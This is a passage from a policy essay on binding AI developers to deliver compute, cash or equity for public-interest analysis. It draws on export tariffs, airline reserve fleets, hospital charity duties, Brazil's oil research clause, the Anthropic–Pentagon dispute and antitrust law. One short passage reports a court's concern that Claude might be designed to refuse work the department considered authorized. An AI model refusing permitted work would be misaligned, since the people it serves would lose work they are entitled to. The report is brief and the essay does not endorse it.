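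It was unclear which law allowed this. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for processing a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

In December 2025 Trump offered a similar bargain for the H200, a much more powerful chip. Liu and Zhang (2025) reported in *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China* that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25% of each sale went to the US government. This time Trump gave the payment a firmer legal form by imposing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips on 14 January 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds.

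TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips shipped directly to China would not incur a US import tariff. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, the government got around this by requiring chips bound for China to enter the United States first for testing, which triggers the tariff. TechSpot reports that chips that stay in the country for American data centers are exempt. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) therefore described the tariff as largely a condition for selling to China. The Supreme Court later ruled against the president's emergency tariffs, but that case concerned a different statute.

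The new form addressed some of the legal objections but not the objection to the bargain itself. If H200s in China threaten American security, a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the danger, and it gives officials a financial reason to approve more sales. Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser on Asia, told a congressional hearing on the day of the tariff that the administration was on the "wrong track". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted the same month that members of Congress remained concerned and that it was uncertain whether China would accept the chips.

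Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The tariff remains, but there are no such sales to tax. American policy is also unsettled. Days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed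 for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million in that last quarter. A government that could obtain such a payment could presumably have asked for chips instead. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so 5% of the chips in Hong Kong would be 30,000 H100-equivalents. But a public body that depended on a share of exports would now be getting nothing, because of decisions by Beijing and Nvidia unrelated to public-interest analysis. A licence condition should therefore require the whole contribution before the first shipment, or a fixed quantity that the company owes even if sales stop.

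### Airliners pledged for emergencies

Since the early 1950s, the US military has relied on a procurement condition to secure aircraft for emergencies. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines that pledge aircraft and crews may compete for the military's peacetime flying. The airlines own and operate the aircraft throughout. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002), a review by Congress's audit agency, counted 927 pledged aircraft in October 2002, about 15% of the American commercial fleet.

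An airline earns points for each aircraft it pledges, based on the aircraft's capacity and speed. The points determine how much of the peacetime business the airline can bid for. That business came to $1.28 billion in the 2002 fiscal year, or about $1.4 million for each pledged aircraft. The military inspects the airlines every year. They must have at least four crews for each aircraft and can't count anyone with duties in the National Guard or Reserve, because the same emergency might call them away. The contract clause suggested earlier against promising the same chips twice has the same purpose.

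The Defense Department can call up the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to a national mobilization. Airlines must respond within 24 hours in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. The department has activated the fleet three times.

| Activation | Aircraft called up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991 | 38 at first, more in January 1991 | Airlines supplied all 38 within 24 hours |
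| Iraq war, February 2003 | 47 passenger aircraft | The department did not need to activate the cargo aircraft |
| Evacuation of Afghanistan, August 2021 | 18 | Flights began the next day |

The fleet's first activation was its hardest test. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1992) found that the airlines completed more than 96% of their 5,311 missions and carried about two thirds of the passengers flown to the Gulf. The 2021 activation was much smaller. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists aircraft from six airlines, which took evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan and did not fly into Kabul. Host's *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* reports that the flights started on 23 August, a day after the order.

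This is the best record of any precedent for making companies hand over capacity in an emergency, but the airlines had less reason to break their promise than an AI developer would. The military paid them its peacetime rate for every mission, and they had spare aircraft because the Gulf crisis had reduced commercial air travel. By January 1991 they had volunteered 56 more aircraft than they were obliged to provide, and the auditors warned that the military could not count on such luck again. In an AI race, demand for chips would be highest when the government called for them.

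The airlines' pledge also costs them little in most years, because the military rarely calls on it. A developer that reserved 50,000 H100-equivalents all year in return for a $100 million contract would get $2,000 of business per chip, though each chip could earn about $26,000 if rented out at $3 an hour. An emergency option would be more realistic. For example, a developer could provide a small share every week and promise 50,000 H100-equivalents for up to 30 days in an emergency, at a price agreed in advance. Those 30 days are about 8% of a full year's supply.

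The incentive has to reach the companies whose capacity the government wants. One cargo airline held 41% of the points awarded to cargo carriers in 2002 but got about 4% of the peacetime cargo business, because the military mostly wanted Boeing 747s and the airline had smaller aircraft. Some airlines in this position suggested they might pledge less or leave. In November 2026 an Air Force commander warned that manufacturers were building too few large aircraft to keep the fleet strong, according to Aviation Week's *USAF: Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

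Paying in advance worked badly for the military, which spent $582 million between 1983 and 1990 modifying 23 airliners to carry heavy cargo but acquired no ownership interest in them. Most were in the fleet of Pan Am, which filed for bankruptcy on 8 January 1991, nine days before the second activation order of the war. Within months, leaseholders who owed the military nothing took back six of the aircraft. Pan Am owed the military a refund of more than $123 million for those six, but the auditors doubted that the military could recover the full amount. A government that subsidizes a developer's data center in return for future compute should take a legal interest in the chips.

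### Free care that American hospitals owed

The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 paid for much of the hospital building in the United States after the Second World War. A hospital that took the money promised to provide a "reasonable volume" of care to people unable to pay, unless it could not afford to. It also promised to serve everyone living in its area.

For about 25 years, hardly anyone enforced the first promise. The federal government didn't define a reasonable volume, and it left supervision to state agencies whose main task was getting hospitals built. The hospitals already had the money, so officials had little left to withhold.

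Patients changed this by suing. In *Cook v. Ochsner Foundation Hospital* (1970), low-income residents of New Orleans sued hospitals that had taken Hill-Burton money. A federal court ruled that they could enforce the hospitals' promise because Congress had meant to help people like them, even though the act did not mention such suits. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in a Colorado case in 1972. The residents in *Martinez v. Socoma* lost a similar claim in 1974.

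Under pressure from these cases, the federal health department set a number in 1972. A hospital would generally comply if each year it gave free or cheaper care worth the lesser of

**3% of operating costs (less Medicare and Medicaid payments) or 10% of the federal aid it had received**

The duty lasted for 20 years after the building opened. A hospital with $20 million in relevant operating costs and a $2 million grant would owe 10% of the grant, or $200,000, each year, because that is less than 3% of the costs. Over 20 years that comes to $4 million, twice the grant, before adjusting for inflation.

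Congress then told the department to investigate compliance and allowed patients to sue if it dismissed their complaint or failed to act on it within six months. Rules issued in 1979 required hospitals to make up any shortfall in later years. Hospitals have provided more than $6 billion of free or reduced-cost care under the program since 1980.

The number and the right to sue made the difference, and a compute condition could include both from the start. The condition should explicitly give the beneficiary that right, because federal courts have become much less willing to infer one. A six-month wait would be too long in a race.

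### Brazil's research clause

Brazil has attached a research duty to its oil concessions since 1998. When a field is large and productive enough to owe an extra levy called the special participation, the company must spend 1% of the field's gross revenue on research and development. Under the standard concession contract, at least half of that money goes to universities and institutes accredited by the oil regulator, ANP. The company can spend much of the rest in its own laboratories. A field with gross revenue of 20 billion reais in a year would generate 200 million for research, including at least 100 million for outside institutions.

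The amount grows with production, and officials already measure it to collect royalties. Both features make it better designed than a pledge of "compute secured to date". A compute condition could likewise use a figure that someone already audits, such as the number of chips on which the developer claims depreciation.

Deciding what counts as research has been harder. Companies report their spending every year, and ANP can reject items it considers routine engineering or ordinary business costs. The company then has to spend the same amount again on something that qualifies. Reviewing projects one by one is slow, so a company may not learn for years that an expense didn't count. ANP issued detailed rules in 2005 and rewrote them in 2015, partly to settle which prototypes, equipment and supplier projects were eligible.

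The size of the base has also caused disputes. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, and its partners declared the huge Tupi discovery to be two fields. ANP treated it as one, and the companies went to arbitration. The dispute was mainly over the special participation, whose rate rises with a field's output, but the research duty also applies field by field. A developer could similarly try to avoid a condition by splitting its chips among several subsidiaries, each below the size at which the condition applies.

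The Brazilian state has also used the clause for its own programs. In the early 2010s ANP let Petrobras count spending on oil-industry job training and on Science Without Borders, a government program that sent students abroad, toward its obligation. Both may have been worthwhile, but neither was research in the ordinary sense, and they used money that could have gone to projects universities had proposed. Petrobras had no reason to object because it had to spend the money anyway. A finance ministry and a developer could similarly agree to count the ministry's own IT work as public-interest analysis.

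### When the enforcer is also the client

The main objection to these conditions is that the government enforcing them has conflicting interests. It also wants the developer's products, and its politicians may dislike the analysis. It could trade away the public's compute for something else it wanted, or steer the work toward convenient answers.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet was reliable partly because the military itself wanted the aircraft. Under Hill-Burton, poor patients wanted the hospital care, but the officials in charge had other priorities. Public-interest analysis is closer to Hill-Burton, and the government may have even less reason to enforce the pledges, since a budget office could use its compute to show that a minister's figures are wrong.

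The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how forcefully a government can use its position as a customer. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for such work. The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions.

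On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic told a court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

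Those sums are far larger than the original contract. The government's main leverage came from threatening the company's other customers, and it is unclear whether that is lawful. In August the federal court in California ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The judge accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a different statute. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

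Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

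Under the California ruling, an agency could still decline to renew a contract with a developer that had not delivered its share of compute. It would be on much weaker legal ground if it ordered thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the developer. But the calculation above suggests that losing the contract may be too small a penalty to make a developer keep a large pledge during a race.

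The government also found it hard to do without the product. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, an under secretary emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new agreement. By April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. If officials want a model that badly, a developer may doubt that they would give it up because a budget office had not received a month of compute. The threat to drop a developer is more credible when several developers have models of similar quality, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

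The department wanted fewer limits on its own use of the models, and none of this pressure was meant to obtain compute for the public. Governments have also used purchasing to influence what models produce. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as the order defined those terms. Its supporters wanted to keep slanted answers out of government work. But an office that judges the government's policies should not be limited to models that meet that government's definition of neutrality.

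A budget office could also lose its compute because of a dispute it had no part in. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury and the health department had cut off Claude. The General Services Administration, which had agreed in 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of government, suspended it on its own AI platform. Legislative analysts using pledged inference through that platform would have lost it too. The condition should therefore name a beneficiary outside the executive branch, require the developer to deliver the compute directly to that beneficiary, and let the beneficiary sue both the developer and the agency.

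The contract could also require the developer to put a copy of the model on machines that the beneficiary controls. According to the court's order, Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Defense Department's systems. Such a copy would protect the budget office from a developer that changed its mind, but not from a government that ordered the model removed. In March 2026 the department gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system.

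## The case for money or equity instead of reserved compute

A budget office that relied on pledged Claude inference would have lost it when the General Services Administration suspended the model. An office with money could have switched to another developer the same day. That is one reason to ask developers for cash or equity rather than an in-kind share, which is an obligation to provide compute or access. But the office can use money for analysis only if someone will sell it compute when it needs it.

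### Why money may be better than chips

Money is easier to count than compute. If a developer owes $300 million and pays $250 million, it is $50 million short, and nobody has to convert chips into H100-equivalents or sort jobs by purpose. Courts also routinely order debtors to pay what they promised. A developer can make an in-kind gift look larger than it is, for example by valuing credits at a list price of $100 million when the spare capacity behind them costs it $40 million.

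An office with money can choose among models. It probably shouldn't check a developer's claims using only that developer's model, and a forecast is more credible if models from several companies agree on it. The office can also use money to hire analysts and buy data, which it can't do with reserved compute.

Reserved chips may also sit idle. At $3 an hour, 50,000 H100-equivalents cost about $1.3 billion a year. If the office has work for them only 30% of the time, it could buy the hours it uses for about $394 million. Even if hours bought at short notice cost twice as much, the total would be about $788 million, still less than the cost of reserving the chips.

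A developer may also find a cash pledge easier to keep in a race. In the earlier example, the gain from redirecting the public's chips rose from $2 billion to $5 billion in a fiercer race, because the developer couldn't buy more chips elsewhere. In such a shortage, an extra $2 billion in cash is worth only about $2 billion to the developer, so strong checks, with an expected cost of breach of $2.4 billion, would still deter the developer from keeping the money. But the office can't buy chips in that shortage either.

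### What equity adds

Shares gain value as a developer grows, whereas a fixed sum can become trivial. Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), making 5% of it worth about $48 billion. That would rent 50,000 H100-equivalents for nearly 37 years at $3 an hour each. A fund that held this stake and spent 5% of its assets each year, roughly what American law requires of private foundations, would have about $2.4 billion a year to spend, close to the cost of 5% of OpenAI's planned compute for 2026.

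Equity also gives the holder a stake in the developer's profits. If shares in an AI company paid for the budget office, a forecast that a new AI tax would do little harm could reduce the office's income. To reduce this conflict, a trustee could gradually sell the shares and buy a broad mix of investments. An April 2026 OpenAI policy paper proposed something similar for the public, a Public Wealth Fund that would hold diversified assets and might pay the returns to citizens. The paper left open how to finance the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). But a diversified fund would gain less than AI shares if an AI boom drove up the price of compute.

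### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI. It may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. The examples don't include forecasting or policy evaluation, though a grant for them would seem to fit.

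The company had not disclosed the baseline when EconoTimes reported on the plan, and the formula can be read in two ways. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company's value triples.

| How the board applies the formula | Fund's share | Value at $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing | 5% | $150 billion |
| Each step is 50% above the last one | 9% | $270 billion |
| Each step is 50% of the baseline | 13% | $390 billion |

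The terms also need to cover what happens when the company issues more stock. If the fund holds a fixed number of shares, selling new ones reduces the percentage of the company it owns. Anthropic, for example, sold about 1.4 billion new shares in November, in its public offering and a private sale alongside it.

Anthropic says the fund, earlier pledges by its founders and employees, and the company's matching gifts will together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic will keep its nonprofit discounts on Claude outside the fund because it considers them commercially valuable too, so the fund gives a budget office no claim on Claude itself.

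### Who could stop Anthropic from changing the fund's purpose

On 26 October, stockholders still had to approve the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since. Approval would let Anthropic set the shares aside, but would not by itself stop the company from using them for something else later.

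The fund is to be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The sole owner of such a company can generally rewrite its rules or close it, unless those rules give someone else a veto. Accountants also treat shares held by a subsidiary much as if the parent company held them. Until the fund gives the shares away or sells them and donates the money, Anthropic has given up very little. In the custody inequality, h (the fraction the developer can take back) is still close to 1.

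State attorneys general supervise charities, but Anthropic chose not to set up the fund as a charity because it wanted to be able to switch between kinds of giving. The fund will also have to disclose less than a charitable foundation would. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

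That leaves people inside the company and its stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, so it could replace directors who diverted the fund's assets. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees choose their own successors, which gives them some independence from management. But the fund's recipients can't make the trustees act. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

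Outside stockholders have less power and less reason to use it. They could sue the directors if they held $2 million of stock, about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. But most of them would gain if the fund were cancelled, because stockholders would then own more of the company.

Independent managers would help, though an owner can sometimes get around them. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the ice cream maker's social mission and have a say over the brand. In 2021 the board moved to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever, which owned the assets, then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. It later spun off its ice cream businesses, so the board could no longer impose costs on it, according to Fortune (2026).

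In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. If that is right, Anthropic should transfer the shares to an independent trustee before a conflict arises and give the trustee a written purpose that the company can't change. Anthropic could still make such a transfer, since it said in October that it would publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

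### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the operating company, worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Any new shares that investors buy in the meantime will reduce the Foundation's percentage.

| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
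|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Limited liability company owned by Anthropic | Nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI |
| Initial stake | 5%, if stockholders approve | About 26% |
| How the stake can grow | The board may add 2% at set increases in value | A warrant for more shares |
| Control over the developer | None announced | Appoints the operating company's directors |
| Who can enforce its purpose | Nobody outside Anthropic, unless the fund's terms say otherwise | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

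OpenAI's arrangement is harder to undo. The operating company can't simply take back the foundation's shares, and the foundation must use its assets for its charitable mission. Its undertakings to the attorneys general add some protection, but the two boards overlap heavily, and the foundation's mission is broad enough that it could spend nothing on public-interest analysis.

A large stake also doesn't guarantee much spending. In March 2026 the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs, according to EconoTimes. That minimum is less than 1% of what its stake was worth at the restructuring. A pledge of equity should therefore state how much the fund must spend each year and how much of that must go to analysis.

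### When money can't buy the analysis

Even a rich fund can't buy access to a model that the developer keeps for its own researchers. It may also have to wait for access to models that developers do sell, because they reserve capacity long in advance. Zinner puts Anthropic's future commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and notes that the company orders capacity well before it expects to use it. A budget office that needed compute in a crisis would be trying to buy chips that others had reserved years earlier.

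Even if capacity is available, its price may rise faster than the fund. Suppose one office receives $300 million a year in cash and another receives 100 million H100-equivalent hours of inference. At $3 an hour, the two are worth the same. If the price doubles to $6, the first office can buy only 50 million hours, while the second still gets 100 million. The table adds a third office whose income rises and falls with a developer's share price.

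| Price per hour | Change in share price | Hours bought with $300 million in cash | Hours received in kind | Hours bought with equity income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Falls by half | 200 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| $3 | None | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| $6 | Rises by half | 50 million | 100 million | 75 million |
| $10 | Doubles | 30 million | 100 million | 60 million |

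The share prices are illustrative. Equity gives some protection because investors may be optimistic about AI companies when compute is scarce, but one developer's shares could still fall if a rival were winning. The in-kind column is based on the developer delivering the compute, although at $10 an hour it could make $1 billion by renting those hours to someone else.

Cash buys more compute as prices fall, so the choice depends partly on which years matter most. An office that expects to do most of its work in calm years should prefer money, while one that exists mainly to help a legislature through a period of very rapid AI progress has more reason to want compute.

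### Combining money with a claim on compute

A pledge can include both money and compute. Fortune (2026) describes a small example, Anthropic's Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits. Each of at least 400 host organizations gets a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude. The grants come to at least $4 million, which the hosts can spend elsewhere if Claude doesn't suit them.

A larger pledge could promise compute and attach a cash penalty for failing to deliver it. For each hour of compute it failed to deliver, the developer would pay the market price on the day it was due, so the penalty would more than triple if the price rose from $3 an hour to $10. The contract should base that price on what several sellers charge, because a developer could otherwise lower it by selling a few hours cheaply to a friendly customer.

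A penalty set at the market price of compute compensates the office only if there is compute to buy. It also barely deters the developer, which could cover the penalty by renting the withheld hours to someone else. So the contract should also require the developer to deliver the missing hours later, much as the Acid Rain Program took back emission allowances in addition to charging fines.

Another hybrid is an option, which would give the office the right, but not the duty, to buy capacity at a fixed price. The office's saving in a given month is

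**hours bought × (market price − fixed price)**

when the market price is higher, and zero otherwise. Suppose the office may buy up to 36 million hours a month at $3. If the market price is $2, it buys elsewhere, and the developer can rent its chips to other customers. If the price is $10, the office pays $108 million for compute worth $360 million and saves $252 million. The developer doesn't have to leave chips idle in the meantime, as long as it can free them within an agreed notice period of, say, seven days.

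The office still needs money to use the option. A budget of $300 million a year would cover less than three months at the full amount, so an option works best alongside a fund. The option should also specify which models the developer must supply and require delivery of actual compute. If the developer could settle by paying the $252 million difference, the office would again have money but perhaps nobody to buy compute from.

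An option is also worth most when the developer most wants to keep the chips. At a market price of $10 an hour, the developer would lose $252 million a month by honoring the option, and more if the compute were worth more than that to its own research. The option therefore needs the same protection as an in-kind share, such as a custodian that controls enough of the chips to deliver the compute when the office gives notice.

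## Where the positions part: speed, rivals, waivers and independence

Any of these mechanisms could give a parliament's budget office the work of 50,000 H100-equivalents in a calm year, but they differ more when developers are racing each other. Some restore lost compute much faster than others, some depend on rivals making the same sacrifice, and some let one official suspend the duty. They also differ in how freely the office can publish an answer that the developer or the government dislikes.

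### A pledge broken in month six

Suppose a developer with one million H100-equivalents starts delivering a 5% share in January 2027. In early June, a rival releases a better model. The developer then moves nearly all of the public's chips to its own research. It still answers the budget office's requests, but it uses a smaller model that needs only a few thousand chips and gives it the old model's name. The office gets as many answers as before, but they are worse.

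The table gives estimates of how long an outsider would need to show that this was a breach, and how long the office would wait for its compute. All times are measured from the breach. They are rough because nobody has yet enforced a compute pledge.

| Mechanism | Breach noticed | Compute restored | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | 1–10 months | Only if the developer chooses | Press report on OpenAI's 20% pledge |
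| Fortnightly audited reports | 3–5 weeks | Only if the developer chooses | Two weeks of reporting, then one to three weeks of checks |
| Legal minimum, monthly make-up | 3–5 weeks | 2–3 months, or longer after an appeal | Audited reports, then a larger delivery the next month |
| Legal minimum, annual make-up | About 14 months | About 16 months | Timetable for American health insurers |
| Contract with audit rights | 3–5 weeks | About 4 months | 53 days from suit to order against AstraZeneca, plus six weeks to prepare the suit and comply |
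| Charter, or agreement with an attorney general | 1–10 months | More than a year | California took about four months just to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack |
| Custodian with its own chips | 30 days, if the developer withholds a new model | No chips lost; about 4 months for the model | The developer can't reach the chips, but a court may have to enforce the model clause |
| Government contract or licence condition | 4–6 weeks | 2–3 months, if officials act | Monthly certificates, then a few weeks of negotiation |
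| Cash | One day | Days if others have capacity to sell, otherwise months | A missed payment is obvious |

Officials can move faster than courts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that US export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026 lasted only 18 days. But officials can also decide not to act.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what the developer gains in the meantime. Raising research from 45% to 50% of compute makes it about 5.4% faster. If the developer keeps the chips for d months, it gets ahead of where it would otherwise have been by

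**months gained = 0.94 × (1 − 2^(−d/12))**

The developer would gain about three days in two months, six in four months and 17 in sixteen months. On these figures, a court that takes four months is quick enough to stop the developer from gaining much. But if the share were large, and the developer cut its safety research from 25% of compute back to 5% and used the difference for capabilities research, it would gain about 17 days in two months and a month in four.

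The budget office has to work faster than the court does. If it has ten days to assess a bill before a vote in June, a court order in October comes too late. Only chips held by a custodian, or cash to buy compute in a market with spare capacity, would keep its work going. The case for placing a small share of chips in custody therefore depends more on the deadlines public bodies face than on the developer's lead over its rivals.

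New technology might shorten the time to detection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes devices on a data center's network cables that record evidence of what the chips ran. The developer would keep the records but give the verifier a signed digital fingerprint of each one, so the developer couldn't rewrite them later. The verifier could then demand a random sample and examine it in a secure environment that reveals only an agreed summary. If 5% of the fleet is doing work that doesn't match the log, and the verifier draws 60 records a week, weighted by job size, each week's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

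A drill could replace some of these estimates with measurements. The developer would downgrade the service on an unannounced date, and parliament would time how long the office and the auditor took to prove the downgrade. Only a real lawsuit can show how fast a court would order delivery. If courts did so within ten days, custody would lose most of its speed advantage.

### Pledges that take effect when rivals sign

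On Gan's figures, a 5% pledge could probably hold even if competitors were not bound by a similar pledge, but a 25% pledge probably could not. In either case, a developer may be unwilling to go first.

One option is a conditional pledge, which each developer signs now but which takes effect only when enough others have signed. The Paris climate agreement similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. For compute, who signs matters as well as how many. If a developer's closest rival stays out, signatures from four weaker companies barely reduce what the developer stands to lose. The condition could therefore require the signatories to include the three largest developers and to hold 75% of the top ten's compute.

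A company could sign for the publicity, expecting the condition would never be met. To make that less attractive, the pledge could require 1% from the first day and the rest later.

The terms on which developers may stop delivering also need care. Suppose five developers have a million H100-equivalents each and owe 50,000 each, and all may stop delivering if one does. One developer's breach could then deprive the public of all 250,000. It would be safer to let the others cut their shares by at most half, only after an auditor has confirmed the breach, and only while it lasts.

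### What antitrust law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. Just Security warns that an agreement to limit the release of new models might fall into this category, because it could look like a restraint on output. A joint compute pledge seems less likely to be treated this way, since the chips would keep running. But developers would have less capacity to sell, which could raise prices.

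Even a court that weighed the pledges' benefits might disregard those to the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defense of engineers' ban on competitive bidding. A court would probably reject better budget forecasts as a defense too.

Developers could ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion first, but the answer often takes months. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Even a favorable opinion wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Promising the compute separately to the same trustee may not help either, because courts can infer an agreement among rivals from linked promises to a third party.

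The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would create an exemption. It covers two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could share information or "assistance", which includes hardware, to deal with a listed AI security risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit AI development or release in order to reduce such a risk, after giving the Justice Department written notice.

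The listed risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Sharing chips for research on keeping AI under control might qualify, but sharing them to estimate the cost of a wage-insurance proposal would not. Combining the two in one pledge could leave both unprotected, because the bill protects only cooperation that companies can prove serves the security purpose almost exclusively.

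The notices would also stay secret, so a budget office might never learn what its suppliers had agreed. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop even a well-meant agreement if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

A Just Security article, whose writers gave the bill's sponsors input, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Antitrust specialists are warier of exemptions. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed experts about agreements to slow AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

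Supporters in Congress have also tried a faster route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense policy bill. A law that set the share of compute developers must provide would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with each other.

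### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that could administer a joint pledge. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

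According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July proposal included a power to slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, partly to pay for the compute that large-scale testing needs, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The plan reserves none of that compute for public-interest analysis.

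*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese business-news report by 李, says one of the planned body's tasks would be to specify how developers should carry out safety commitments they have already made voluntarily. If so, the body could require developers that pledge a percentage of their compute to state the total it is calculated from, which OpenAI never did for its 20% pledge. The report also says that membership is undecided and that Meta is expected to be outside the first round of assessments.

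The companies modeled their planned AI body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's power comes largely from federal law, which requires most brokers to belong to it if they do business with the public. Expulsion can therefore close a firm. A federal agency also oversees FINRA's rules. The AI body has no comparable legal backing, and the companies have not announced its enforcement powers. If it expelled a developer for breaking a compute pledge, the developer could continue its business as before, though it would lose some goodwill.

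Meta may not want to join a conditional pledge. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers and finds that Meta rejects reviews before release and doesn't mention outside audits. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. A pledge that needed Meta's signature might therefore never take effect.

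### Developers in China

American antitrust exemptions and standards bodies do not bind Chinese developers. The head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Raising the safety share to 25% would use up half to three quarters of the remaining lead.

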